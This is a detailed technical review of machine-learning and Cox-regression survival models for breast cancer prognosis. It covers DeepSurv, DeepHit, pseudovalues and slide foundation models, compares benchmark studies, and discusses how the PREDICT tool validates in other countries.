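The term "machine learning" covers quite different models. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, a study of 1,231 patients, used three kinds of boosting. CoxBoost builds up the coefficients of an ordinary Cox formula, so it does not fit nonlinear effects on its own. LightGBM and XGBoost build trees. The study's version of XGBoost models the time until the event instead of the hazard, and a censored patient contributes the probability that her event occurs after her follow-up ends.

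### DeepSurv and the partial likelihood

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. With enough layers and weights, the network can represent very complicated relationships.

DeepSurv replaces the linear part of the Cox model with a neural network. The network takes the patient's characteristics x and outputs a single number h(x), which is used in place of the prognostic index Xb. Faraggi and Simon first tried this in 1995 with one hidden layer of two or three nodes, but later studies found no improvement on the ordinary Cox model. Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2016) returned to the idea in *DeepSurv*, using more layers and newer training techniques.

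They trained the network on the same quantity that statisticians use to fit a Cox model, the partial likelihood:

L = product, over every patient i who had the event, of exp(h(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(h(xⱼ))

The denominator sums over every patient j, including patient i, who was still under observation and event-free just before patient i's event. Each fraction is the model's probability that patient i had the event at that moment, given that one of these patients did.

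Suppose the network's scores for the five invented patients from the C-index example give relative hazards, exp(h(x)), of 4 for Anna, 3 for Dina, 2.5 for Carol, 2 for Beth and 1 for Eve. Anna relapsed first, when all five were at risk, so her fraction is 4/12.5 = 0.32. Beth's is 2/8.5 = 0.24, Dina's is 3/4 = 0.75, and Eve's is 1 because she was the only one left. The product of the four fractions is 0.056. Carol, who was censored at three years, has no fraction, but her hazard is included in the denominators for Anna and Beth. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to raise the product. For instance, doubling Beth's hazard to 4 would raise it to 0.079.

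In a large study, a denominator can include nearly every patient, which makes each training step slow. Programs therefore work on small batches and calculate the denominators within each batch. Kvamme and colleagues found that comparing each patient who had an event with one randomly chosen patient at risk was often enough.

DeepSurv can model curved effects and interactions between variables, but it keeps the Cox model's assumption that the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant over time. Liu and Min (2026) write in *Token-Level Cross-Modal Transformer* that their DeepSurv component captures non-proportional hazards, but their formula multiplies one shared baseline by a factor that does not change with time, so the hazards stay proportional. Cox-Time, by Kvamme and colleagues, removes the assumption by making time an input to the network.

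### From a relative score to a probability

If every hazard in the example doubled, Anna's fraction would become 8/25, which is still 0.32, and the other fractions would also stay the same. In general, adding the same constant to every patient's score leaves the partial likelihood unchanged. Training therefore determines only how patients' hazards compare with one another. A score of 1.2 means a higher risk than a score of 0.8, but neither corresponds to a particular percentage.

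To get a percentage, researchers must add a baseline, as in the ordinary Cox model. The usual method, the Breslow estimator, goes back to the training patients once the network is finished:

H₀(t) = sum, over every event up to time t, of 1 / Σ exp(h(xⱼ))

risk by time t = 1 − exp(−H₀(t) × exp(h(x)))

H₀(t) is the accumulated baseline hazard, and exp(−H₀(t)) is the baseline survival curve. The denominators are the same as before. In the example, the five-year value of H₀ is 1/12.5 + 1/8.5 + 1/4 = 0.448. Eve's five-year risk is 1 − exp(−0.448), or 36%, and Anna's is 1 − exp(−4 × 0.448), or 83%. These risks are high because three of the five women relapsed within five years. Doubling every hazard would halve H₀ and leave both percentages unchanged.

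Because the baseline comes from the training patients, it may not suit a population with a better or worse outlook. If researchers publish the network without the baseline, others can calculate the C-index on their own patients, but they can't calculate the ICI or the net benefit unless they estimate a baseline themselves.

### DeepHit

*DeepHit*, by Lee, Zame and colleagues, predicts probabilities directly, so it needs no separate baseline. It divides follow-up into months. For each patient, the network gives a probability for every combination of month and cause of death, and these probabilities add up to 1. The five-year risk of death from breast cancer is the sum of the first 60 monthly probabilities for that cause. The model therefore includes competing risks from the start and allows hazard ratios to change over time.

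The first part of the training loss is smaller when the network gives a higher probability to what happened. If a woman died of breast cancer in month 40, her loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability for that month and cause. If a woman was censored in month 60, her loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability that she survives beyond that month. If the network puts her total risk of death by then at 15%, her loss is −log(0.85). This part of the loss can be calculated patient by patient, so training in batches needs no approximation. *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) notes this practical advantage for discrete-time methods in general.

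The second part compares pairs of patients. If one woman died in month 40 and another lived longer, the loss is smaller when the first woman's predicted risk at month 40 is higher. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two predictions widens, even when their order is already right, so this part can improve the ranking while making the predicted percentages less accurate. Kvamme and colleagues saw this when they chose DeepHit's settings by C-index. This favoured settings that gave the ranking part more weight, and the resulting models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated.

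*CenTime* (2023) describes drawbacks of using many short intervals in models of this type. More intervals mean more weights to estimate, which makes the model more likely to fit noise. Some months may contain no deaths in the training data. The output layer also treats months 40 and 41 as separate categories, without encoding that they are adjacent.

### Pseudovalues

Another approach leaves the learning method alone and changes the outcome data. It replaces each patient's outcome, censored or not, with a number called a pseudovalue, which any regression method can then fit. *Dynamic Prediction of Alternating Recurrent Events via Neural Network* (2026) credits the idea to a 2003 paper by Andersen and colleagues. For survival to time t among n patients, the formula is:

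pseudovalue of patient i = n × S(t) − (n − 1) × S₋ᵢ(t)

S(t) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from all the patients, and S₋ᵢ(t) is the estimate without patient i. The difference between them reflects how much patient i contributed to the overall estimate. For the five invented patients, the estimated chance of being recurrence-free at five years is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3.

| Patient left out | Estimate from the other four | Her pseudovalue |
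|---|---|---|
| Anna (recurrence at 1 year) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Beth (recurrence at 2 years) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Carol (censored at 3 years) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dina (recurrence at 4 years) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Eve (recurrence at 6 years) | 0 | 1.5 |

Without censoring, each pseudovalue would be 1 for a woman who was well at five years and 0 for one who was not. Censoring can push individual values below 0 or above 1, as it does for Dina and Eve, but the five values still average 0.3. A regression model estimates averages among similar patients, so such values matter little in a large sample.

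*DNNSurv* (Zhao and Feng, 2019) applies the method to a series of time intervals. It calculates a pseudovalue for each patient's chance of surviving each interval, given that she reached its start, and trains an ordinary regression network on these values. Multiplying the predicted chances gives a survival probability without a baseline. The basic version assumes that censoring is unrelated to a patient's prospects, which *BDNNSurv* (2021) states explicitly. Recalculating the Kaplan–Meier estimate once per patient is slow in large datasets, but *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) shows how to approximate all the pseudovalues from a single calculation.

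### Models for tumour slides

The models described so far start from a short list of characteristics or from gene measurements. Image models start from a digital scan of a stained tissue slide, which is far too large for a network to process in one piece. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, BRAVE. It is a foundation model, which means that researchers trained a large network on broad data without a specific task in mind and then adapted it to 34 tasks, including diagnosis, receptor status and survival.

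The first step is to find the tissue on the slide and divide its image into square tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each about an eighth of a millimetre across. A large slide can yield more than 3,000 tiles. An encoder, a network with 632 million weights, then converts each tile into 2,560 numbers that describe its appearance.

The encoder learned to do this without information about patients' outcomes. Xu and colleagues started from Virchow2, a model other researchers had trained on 3.1 million slides from many types of cancer, and continued the training on 57,271 breast slides. They kept Virchow2's original weights fixed and trained about 2 million additional ones. In this training, two copies of the network receive different crops of the same tissue, and one copy learns to produce the same output as the other, which requires it to pick up features of the tissue that persist from crop to crop.

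To predict survival, a model must combine thousands of tile descriptions into one description of the patient. BRAVE does this by attention pooling. A small network gives each tile a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the model takes the weighted average of the tile descriptions. A tile full of dividing tumour cells might receive a large weight and a tile of fat almost none. The network learns to assign these weights from the patients' outcomes, without labels on the tiles. The average does not record where on the slide each tile was, so the model may miss patterns that extend over many tiles.

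A final layer converts the pooled description into a prediction. Only this layer and the pooling network are trained on survival data, while the encoder stays fixed. Xu and colleagues trained them with a negative log-likelihood loss, which is standard in discrete-time models, rather than the Cox partial likelihood. They report survival results as C-indices and hazard ratios between high-risk and low-risk groups, neither of which shows whether a predicted percentage is accurate.

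A slide of the breast tumour does not show a woman's age or how many lymph nodes contain cancer, so it makes sense to combine the slide with other data. The simplest way is to attach the extra numbers to the pooled description before the final layer. Other models let the types of data influence each other earlier. Liu and Min compress a patient's clinical data and four kinds of genetic data into five short lists of numbers. An attention network then adjusts each list using the others before a DeepSurv layer produces the score.

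### Where flexibility helps and what it costs

Flexible models improve most on a straight-line formula when that formula is badly wrong. Katzman and colleagues showed this by training DeepSurv and a Cox model on 4,000 simulated patients with ten characteristics, only two of which affected risk. When the effects were linear, both models had a C-index of 0.774. When risk peaked at middle values and fell on either side, the Cox model's C-index was 0.507, no better than chance, and DeepSurv's was 0.649. An analyst who plotted the data could have added the right curve to the Cox model, as PREDICT's developers did for age.

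Writing the formula by hand becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Ten characteristics form 45 pairs that might interact, which an analyst could check, but 4,000 genes form almost 8 million. For raw images, writing one by hand is impractical. PREDICT, by contrast, uses only a handful of inputs, and specialists have studied the main curves for decades, so a flexible model may add little.

More flexible models need more data, and especially more events, such as recurrences or deaths, which can be few even in a large study. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Survival Analysis for Predicting Cancer Prognosis*, Sun, Chen and Cai (2026) used data from 1,094 breast cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data, but only 133 of them had an event. The first layer of their network connected 4,000 genes to 1,500 nodes, which takes 6 million weights. According to Sun and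 colleagues, earlier Cox networks for gene data performed about as well as a Cox regression with a penalty on large coefficients, possibly because the samples were too small.

Tuning also requires data, because researchers need patients outside the training set to judge each choice of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Kvamme and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each network. Linked national records can supply many more patients, such as the 141,765 English women studied by Clift, Dodwell and colleagues (2023) in *Development and internal-external validation of statistical and machine learning models*.

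Slides and gene measurements with long follow-up are scarce, so researchers increasingly train models on data without outcomes as well. BRAVE's encoder was trained on more than 113 million tiles from breast slides, but the model that predicts disease-free survival from biopsies had only 303 patients for training and internal testing. Sun and colleagues added 3,409 gene samples without outcomes to their training data and report that the C-index rose from 0.81 to 0.90. A C-index of 0.90 is far above the usual range for breast cancer, and the test patients came from random splits of the same collection, so the result needs confirmation in patients from elsewhere.

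## Studies that train both kinds of model on the same records

When researchers train a regression model and a machine learning model on the same patients, variables and outcome, any difference in accuracy comes from the algorithms or from how carefully the researchers set each one up. Because the regression model is newly fitted to those records, the result does not show whether either model is better than PREDICT or any other published tool.

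### The English cohort

Clift and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of this kind in 2023. They linked records from general practices, hospitals, the national cancer registry and death certificates for 141,765 English women diagnosed with invasive breast cancer between 2000 and 2020. The women had cancers of every stage, including stage IV, which has spread to distant organs. The outcome was death from breast cancer within ten years, and 20,367 women died of the disease during follow-up. The researchers left treatments out of the inputs because they intended the models for use soon after diagnosis.

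They built four models. The Cox model treated women who died of other causes as censored. They trained the other three, a competing-risks regression, XGBoost and a neural network, on pseudovalues for the ten-year risk of breast cancer death. The network was small, with 26 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 nodes each and about 1,800 weights.

Clift and colleagues tested the models with internal-external cross-validation, in which each part of a dataset is used in turn as the test set. They trained the models on women diagnosed before 2010 and tested them on women diagnosed later, with a separate result for each of ten regions. They then pooled the regional results and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new region would probably fall.

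| Model | C-index (prediction interval) | Calibration slope (prediction interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.858 (0.843 to 0.873) | 1.11 (1.03 to 1.18) |
| Competing-risks regression | 0.849 (0.821 to 0.876) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.45) |
| Neural network | 0.847 (0.816 to 0.878) | 1.04 (0.62 to 1.45) |
| XGBoost | 0.821 (0.805 to 0.837) | 1.08 (0.84 to 1.33) |

All four C-indices are far above the roughly 0.65 that simple Cox models reached in the German women with affected nodes. Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of patients. A cohort of all stages contains many pairs in which one woman has stage IV disease and the other has a small stage I tumour, and almost any model can rank the first as higher risk.

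The neural network had the best average calibration slope, but also the widest prediction interval. In one new region its predictions might be much too extreme, and in another much too close together. The Cox model's slope was slightly too high almost everywhere, so a single correction would suit most regions. Differences in ethnic diversity accounted for an estimated 61% of the regional variation in the network's C-index and for none of the variation in the Cox model's, though ten regions are few for such an estimate. (The paper also reports calibration-in-the-large, but for every model the figure equals the slope minus 1, so it seems to repeat the same estimate.)

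The calibration curves showed problems that were not visible in the average slopes. The Cox model slightly overestimated risk, but its curve stayed close to the ideal line. XGBoost overestimated risk for women with predictions below 40%, who made up most of the cohort. Among women with stage IV cancer, the network's calibration slope was only 0.13, so the differences in risk it predicted between these women were much larger than the differences in their outcomes.

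In the decision curves, the two regression models generally had the higher net benefit. The neural network had the lowest, even though it ranked patients better than XGBoost did. For stage I tumours, both machine-learning models had a negative net benefit at some thresholds, which is worse than treating no one.

### How fair the English comparison was

Clift and colleagues gave XGBoost and the neural network the variables they had selected for the competing-risks regression. They kept a yes-or-no variable only if it changed the risk by roughly 10% or more in a regression, with P below 0.01. A variable that matters only in combination with another could fail this test, though a tree or a network might have used it. The machine-learning models did not receive the regression's nonlinear terms and interactions, but this probably made little difference, since they can learn both on their own.

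Clift and colleagues selected variables separately for the Cox model, which kept more of them than the competing-risks regression. They also reweighted the C-index for censoring in the other three models but not in the Cox model. In the German data, reweighting alone changed the C-index by 0.018 for the same predictions. The Cox model's lead of 0.011 over the neural network could therefore come from the extra variables or the different C-index formula. Its lead of 0.037 over XGBoost is harder to explain this way.

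The fairest comparison in the study is between the competing-risks regression and the neural network, which used the same variables, pseudovalues and C-index formula. They performed about equally, with C-indexes of 0.849 and 0.847 respectively.

Missing data may also have affected the result. About 93% of the women lacked at least one item. The cancer's stage was missing for 48% and its oestrogen receptor status for 63%. The researchers used multiple imputation to make 50 copies of the dataset, each with the gaps filled by plausible values. They fitted the regressions to each copy and averaged the coefficients. Trees and network weights cannot be averaged this way, so for the machine-learning models the researchers stacked the copies into one table of about 7 million rows, in which every woman appears 50 times. If some of a woman's copies are used to train a model and others to validate it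 during tuning, the model can score better by memorising her.

The imputation method relies on regression equations, so the filled-in values tend to follow simple patterns. This obscures any complicated pattern involving stage or receptors, including some that a flexible model might have found. The equations also included whether each woman had died. Statisticians recommend this when fitting a model, but Clift and colleagues used the same completed data for testing. A test patient's missing stage was therefore filled in partly from her outcome, which probably raised the C-index of all four models.

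These flaws make it unclear whether the Cox model ranked women better than the network. They are a less convincing explanation for the erratic calibration of both machine-learning models, because the competing-risks regression used the same incomplete records and its calibration was smoother.

### A benchmark on 34 datasets

A study of one cohort cannot show whether its result is typical. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, compared 19 models on 34 public datasets. They call the study neutral because they had no new model to promote and because they invited the software's maintainers to comment on the settings. They found only two earlier neutral studies that compared several kinds of machine learning on data with few variables. One used three datasets, and the other left every model at its default settings.

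The datasets each have between 2 and 26 variables and at least 100 events. Two cover breast cancer, with 2,232 and 1,903 patients. Others cover transplants, hard-drive failures and cat adoption, so the benchmark tests survival methods in general.

Burk and colleagues tuned each model for 50 rounds per adjustable setting. They ran the whole benchmark twice, choosing the settings by C-index in one run and by integrated Brier score in the other. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and the integrated version averages it over the follow-up period. A lower score is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it.

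They then ranked the models on each dataset and tested whether any model's average rank differed from the Cox model's. No model was significantly better than Cox by either C-index or Brier score. Four models had a higher average rank than Cox by C-index, including one ordinary statistical survival model. Only two did by Brier score: CoxBoost and an oblique random survival forest, which splits patients on combinations of variables. The Cox-based version of XGBoost was significantly worse than the Cox model. Many machine-learning methods that matched Cox on the C-index did worse on the Brier score, much as the network did in the English decision curves.

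Average ranks do not show how large the differences between models were, and a lack of significance does not prove that two models are equal. When a model ran out of time or memory, Burk and colleagues gave it the score of the Kaplan–Meier curve, which makes the same prediction for everyone and has a C-index of 0.5. All four forest programs failed every time on a dataset of 26,574 records, while the Cox model did not fail on any dataset. Flexible methods should have their best chance on large datasets, so the benchmark may understate what forests can do with enough computing power.

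The Cox model did not perform best on every measure. One calibration test, which the researchers describe as experimental, put it among the poorly calibrated models and three of the forests among the best calibrated.

None of the 19 models that Burk and colleagues compared was a neural network, which is the study's most important limitation for assessing deep learning. They left out DeepSurv and DeepHit because they could not get stable software for them. The study later appeared in *Bioinformatics* as *A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data* (2026).

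A study of another cancer helps to explain why the Cox model is so hard to outperform. Spreafico, Hazewinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning versus Cox Models for Predicting Overall Survival*, used trial data on 1,965 patients with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, and eight characteristics known at surgery. Three of these violated the assumption of constant hazard ratios, so the researchers fitted both an ordinary Cox model and an extended one that let those three effects change over time. They also tried 10,108 settings for a random survival forest and 50 for a neural network with one hidden layer.

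In 393 test patients, the ordinary Cox model had a C-index of 0.717, the extended model 0.719, the forest 0.719 and the network 0.712. Correcting the assumption hardly changed how the model ranked patients by risk, but it made age the second most important variable, whereas age was among the least important in the other three models.

### Studies that put machine learning ahead

Some comparisons do favour machine learning. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *The Application and Comparison of Machine Learning Models*, studied 22,176 women treated at a cancer centre in Shanghai and set aside 6,653 for testing. A random survival forest predicted overall survival with a C-index of 0.827, against 0.814 for a Cox model (P = 0.003). Unlike Clift and colleagues, they did not use the outcome to impute missing values.

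The gain was real but small, and the forest's predicted probabilities were about as accurate as the Cox model's. The Brier scores were 0.045 for the forest and 0.044 for the Cox model at five years, and 0.093 and 0.094 at ten years. For their online calculator, Xiao and colleagues used a Cox model with a penalty on large coefficients, because the forest needed too much memory for a website and was harder to interpret.

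Maia, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning and cancer survival* that a Dutch study of 36,958 patients found a much larger gap. XGBoost had a C-index of 0.73, while a Cox model, a random survival forest and a survival support vector machine all scored between 0.63 and 0.64. A forest can also fit curves and interactions, so flexibility alone cannot explain XGBoost's lead. The remaining explanations are the details of the method or its tuning, and readers would want to see the result repeated on other records.

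Maia and colleagues used records of 141,726 women with breast cancer from the São Paulo state hospital cancer registry. They trained six machine-learning models to predict death from any cause and tested them on 28,346 of the women. The best was a version of XGBoost that models time to death, with a C-index of 0.785. A version of XGBoost based on the Cox model reached 0.702. The difference of 0.083 between these two versions is larger than most differences between machine learning and regression.

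The São Paulo study cannot show that machine learning beats regression, because it did not include a Cox model, as Maia and colleagues acknowledge. They say they left it out because its assumption of constant hazard ratios might have forced them to drop variables. But the Cox-based XGBoost makes the same assumption, and the osteosarcoma study suggests that violating it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Maia and colleagues compare their 0.785 with the Dutch figure of 0.73, but the two figures come from different patients and variables.

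Despite several attempts, Maia and colleagues also could not get survival curves from the winning model that matched observed survival, so it can only rank women by risk. A gradient boosting model that produced usable curves scored 0.782, so it would be the better choice for most purposes.

### Small hospital datasets

Most hospitals have far fewer records than the English or Brazilian registries. The Italian CORALAINE study trained five machine-learning and four deep-learning models on 572 women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer who had chemotherapy before surgery. The inputs were routine clinical and pathology data from before and after the operation. The best deep-learning model had a C-index of 0.70 for disease-free survival and 0.68 for overall survival. Its advantage over simpler machine-learning models was modest, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI model boosts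 survival prediction accuracy after neoadjuvant chemotherapy in breast cancer*. In that article, the oncologist Rodrigo Dienstmann concludes that interpretable models may be enough for small datasets.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, published in November 2026, is more favourable to machine learning. The researchers trained a Cox model and five machine-learning models on 861 women from one hospital in Jiangsu, China, and tested them on another 370 from the same hospital and on 304 American patients. They chose XGBoost, which had a C-index of 0.750 in the American patients. The 95% confidence interval was 0.654 to 0.843, a range that includes both ordinary and excellent performance.

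The paper's main evidence against the Cox model is a net reclassification index of 0.311 at five years. This index rises when a new model predicts higher risks than the old one for patients who have the event, and lower risks for those who do not. It does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate.

The researchers had divided every variable into categories, such as age under 60 or 60 and over. Neither method can recover a smooth age curve from two groups, so XGBoost could gain an advantage only by modelling interactions between variables.

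The inputs also included treatments given after surgery, and hormone therapy was among the most influential variables. In the Jiangsu Cox model, women who took it had a hazard 72% lower than women who did not. The trials behind PREDICT found that it reduced the hazard of breast cancer death by 32%. The outcomes differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the variable partly identifies women who stayed well enough to start and continue treatment. That information makes a model look accurate, but it is not available when the doctor has to recommend a treatment.

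### A weak comparator

A new model can look impressive because the model it is compared with is poor. *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (Gómez-Méndez, Phromsiri and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same 686 German women as McLernon and colleagues. DeepSurv had the highest C-index (0.642), followed by an extended Weibull regression (0.628), a random survival forest (0.623) and a Cox model (0.594). A Weibull model that used no patient characteristics had the lowest, 0.500.

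The last figure is uninformative, because a model that gives every patient the same survival curve always scores 0.5. A higher score shows only that tumour size, lymph nodes and the other inputs are related to prognosis, which is already well established.

The Cox model was a weak comparator as well. It had one coefficient for each variable, so an increase from 1 to 2 affected nodes raised the hazard by the same proportion as an increase from 21 to 22. McLernon and colleagues tested the three-variable Dutch model, which uses a curve for the effect of node count. It scored 0.652 in the German women, higher than DeepSurv's 0.642.

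Part of that gap comes from the choice of test patients. Gómez-Méndez and colleagues sorted the records so that women with a recurrence came last, then used the last 75 for testing. Since 299 women had a recurrence, all 75 test patients did. The C-index therefore measured only how well each model told earlier recurrences from later ones, not how well it told women who would relapse from those who would stay well, which is what a doctor most needs to know. With only 75 patients, chance can also move a C-index by several hundredths, and the researchers warn that they did not test the differences for significance.

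Weak comparators are often harder to spot than this one. Clift and colleagues criticise the original study of Adjutorium, a machine-learning calculator for women who have had breast cancer surgery, for its choice of comparator. Adjutorium combines several flexible models, but its developers compared it with a Cox model that had no interactions and only one nonlinear term, a fixed curve for age. A reader who sees "Cox regression" in a results table needs to check which nonlinear terms and interactions the model included.

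### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models offer a way around flexible models' need for large datasets. Developers train a large network once, often on artificial datasets, to predict the outcome of a new case from a table of earlier cases. A hospital then supplies its own past records and a new patient's characteristics, and the network predicts that patient's outcome without further training. TabPFN was the first well-known example.

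The original versions were not designed for censored patients. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) handles them by turning survival into a series of yes-or-no questions. With yearly intervals, for example, a woman censored after three years contributes only three rows, each recording no event that year. An ordinary classifier can learn from these rows, and its yearly predictions combine into a survival curve, as in DNNSurv.

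*SurvPFN* (2026) and *Survival In-Context* (2026) instead train the network on artificial survival data from the start. *SurvPFN* compares its model with a Cox model, a random survival forest and DeepSurv on 22 real datasets from medicine, economics and engineering. In *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026), a foundation model's results changed with the type of survival model attached to it, so the foundation model's name alone does not identify the method. *SurvICL*, from October 2026, already lists four earlier competing methods.

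Developers who test their own model are not neutral in Burk and colleagues' sense, and a good average over 22 mixed datasets would not establish how well the model performs in breast cancer. The approach seems most promising for studies the size of CORALAINE. The gain is likely to be smaller in a registry with 20,000 deaths, which already contains enough information to fit the main curves.

### Gene data and images

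The evidence that the two kinds of model tie comes from datasets with a handful of well-understood variables. With gene data, an ordinary Cox model cannot estimate thousands of coefficients from a thousand patients unless researchers penalise large coefficients or select variables first, so the comparison depends on whether they do. Burk and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Spooner and colleagues in which every machine-learning model beat a Cox model fitted to all the variables. The differences were no longer significant when the Cox model was fitted to a selection of them. A 2021 benchmark by Herrmann and colleagues on several types of molecular data also found no significant differences between penalised regression, boosting and forests.

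*Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (Khatibi, 2026) used clinical and genetic data from METABRIC, a large collection of breast tumours, to predict death within five years. The abstract gives a test AUROC of 0.966 for a penalised Cox model and 0.925 for XGBoost, but a table gives 0.967 for XGBoost. The same table gives XGBoost a calibration slope of 0.305, which means its predictions were far too extreme even though it ranked patients very well. Because the two AUROCs for XGBoost conflict, it is unclear which method was better.

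This design does not work for images, because a Cox model cannot use a tumour slide until a network has converted it into numbers. Researchers can then add those numbers to a Cox model that includes tumour size, grade and node count, and measure how much its predictions improve. This tests whether the slide contains prognostic information missing from the pathology report. A neural network might predict no better than regression when both use the pathologist's grade, but still extract prognostic information from the slide that the grade leaves out.

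## New models tested against the published PREDICT tool

For a doctor who already uses PREDICT, the direct test of a new model is to apply both to the same patients. But the new model usually has an advantage unrelated to its algorithm, because its developers trained it on patients from the same hospital or registry as the test patients, whereas PREDICT's formula comes from women in the east of England. If the new model predicts better, it may only have learned the local death rate, and a plain Cox model trained on the same records might also have beaten PREDICT. The size of this advantage depends on how well PREDICT works outside England.

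### PREDICT in other countries

Verheul and colleagues applied PREDICT version 3.1 to registry data on 221,636 Dutch women and 84,928 Swedish women. They counted deaths from any cause within ten years because their data did not separate breast cancer deaths from others. The AUROC was 0.75 in both countries. The calibration intercept, which is 0 when predictions are right on average and positive when they are too low, was 0.13 in the Netherlands and 0.04 in Sweden. The calibration slopes were 1.01 and 1.05. These are good results for a formula that nobody had adjusted to either country, and they leave a new model little room to improve on its calibration.

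Age accounts for much of the AUROC of 0.75. Older women are more likely to die of any cause within ten years, so any model that includes age will rank many pairs of patients correctly. Within single age groups, PREDICT's AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.69. PREDICT will therefore have a lower AUROC in a study that enrols only women of similar age.

PREDICT was less accurate in some groups. Among women aged 40 or under, it overestimated mortality, mostly in those at high risk, with calibration slopes of 0.79 in the Netherlands and 0.85 in Sweden. Among Dutch women over 70, it underestimated mortality (calibration intercept 0.23). PREDICT has no input for lobular cancer, which made up about 12% of cases in both countries. It somewhat underestimated mortality in these women, with intercepts of 0.20 and 0.10, but ranked them by risk about as well as it did other patients.

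Hsiao and colleagues tested PREDICT version 3.0 on 413,280 women from the American SEER registries who had at least ten years of follow-up. In ER-positive disease, it predicted 68,114 deaths from any cause, and 74,326 occurred. In ER-negative disease, it predicted 26,244, and 25,190 occurred. The totals are close partly because PREDICT generally overestimated breast cancer deaths and underestimated deaths from other causes. It also overestimated deaths by over 30% among Asian women with ER-negative cancer and underestimated them by at least 20% among Black women with ER-positive cancer.

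The smallest of these validations, *Validation of the online PREDICT tool* (Magário, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022), applied version 2.1 to 873 women from one Brazilian hospital. For the 743 with ER-positive tumours, predicted five-year survival was 91.0% and observed survival 90.7%. For the 130 with ER-negative tumours, the figures were 84.5% and 76.3%. Magário and colleagues suspect that PREDICT overstated the benefit of chemotherapy for the ER-negative group. But only 39 of those women died, and the confidence interval for their observed survival is 69.1% to 84.3%. The AUROC was 0.72 at five years and 0.67 at ten in both groups.

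PREDICT ranks patients fairly well in new populations, but its percentages can be too high or too low. Hsiao and colleagues argue that giving each population its own baseline hazard would easily improve calibration, and that re-estimating all the coefficients would add little.

### The version matters

PREDICT's accuracy also depends on which version researchers use. Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, compared two versions in Swedish women. For death from any cause, they found:

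| Follow-up | Women | ICI, version 2.2 | ICI, version 3.0 | AUROC, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,883 | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.81 |
| 10 years | 726 | 0.098 | 0.051 | 0.67 |

At ten years, the predictions from PREDICT version 2.2 were off by almost 10 percentage points on average, about twice as much as those from version 3.0. The two versions ranked the women equally well. A new model with a ten-year ICI of 0.07 would look much better calibrated than PREDICT if its developers compared it with version 2.2, but worse if they compared it with version 3.0.

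Some of the remaining error may come from the Swedish records. Of the 726 women in the ten-year analysis, 523 had ER-positive tumours, but the records show hormone therapy for only 261 women. They show no chemotherapy for 65%, which is surprising at this age. If some treatments went unrecorded, PREDICT calculated an untreated risk for women who had been treated, and so overestimated their mortality. This would affect both versions, so the comparison between them still holds. A model trained on the same records would be less affected, because it would learn the death rate of women *recorded* as untreated, and so it would outperform PREDICT by adapting to gaps in the data.

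Adjutorium, the machine-learning calculator whose original comparison with Cox regression Clift and colleagues criticised, has also competed with an older PREDICT. Alaa, Harris and van der Schaar (2023), in *Matters Arising*, report that version 2.1 underestimated survival by 5.47% in a British registry, compared with 0.94% for Adjutorium. The same registry had supplied Adjutorium's training data, from 395,862 patients. (Their subgroup figures need caution. They say PREDICT underestimated survival by 23% in ER-positive patients, which is hard to square with 5.47% overall when most patients are ER-positive.)

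Alaa and colleagues attribute Adjutorium's accuracy to flexible models, more recent patients and a larger sample. Only the first of these is a reason to prefer machine learning. A year later, PREDICT's developers used more recent patients and a larger sample for version 3.0, which still uses Cox models. Adjutorium also ranked patients better than version 2.1 in American registry data, where it had no advantage from training on local patients, although its training data were still newer.

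Alaa and colleagues found that version 2.1 underestimated five-year survival in HER2-positive patients by 16%, compared with 0.9% for Adjutorium. PREDICT also underestimated the survival of HER2-positive patients in ALTTO, a randomised trial, as Agostinetto, de Azambuja and Lambertini (2023) note in *Reply to*. Alaa and colleagues asked the ALTTO researchers to test Adjutorium on the trial's data, which would have been a fairer comparison because neither model had trained on those patients.

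### The West China model

One study shows how much local calibration can contribute to a new model's apparent lead. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Machine Learning Personalized Prognostic Model in an Early Invasive Breast Cancer*, used records of 5,293 women treated at West China Hospital in Sichuan. They trained XGBoost on 3,276 women diagnosed between 2000 and 2012 and tested it on another 1,405 from the same years and on 612 diagnosed in 2013. The 15 inputs included some that PREDICT lacks, such as whether the woman lived in a city and whether she kept to her chemotherapy schedule, which a doctor cannot yet know when deciding on chemotherapy.

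The comparison of the model with PREDICT included 602 women from the first test group and 486 from the second. Both models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84, but they predicted very different numbers of deaths within five years.

| Test women | Cause of death | Observed deaths | West China model | PREDICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 602 diagnosed 2000–2012 | Breast cancer | 27 | 35.1 | 80.6 |
| 602 diagnosed 2000–2012 | Any | 39 | 39.3 | 93.4 |
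| 486 diagnosed in 2013 | Breast cancer | 19 | 25.2 | 52.6 |
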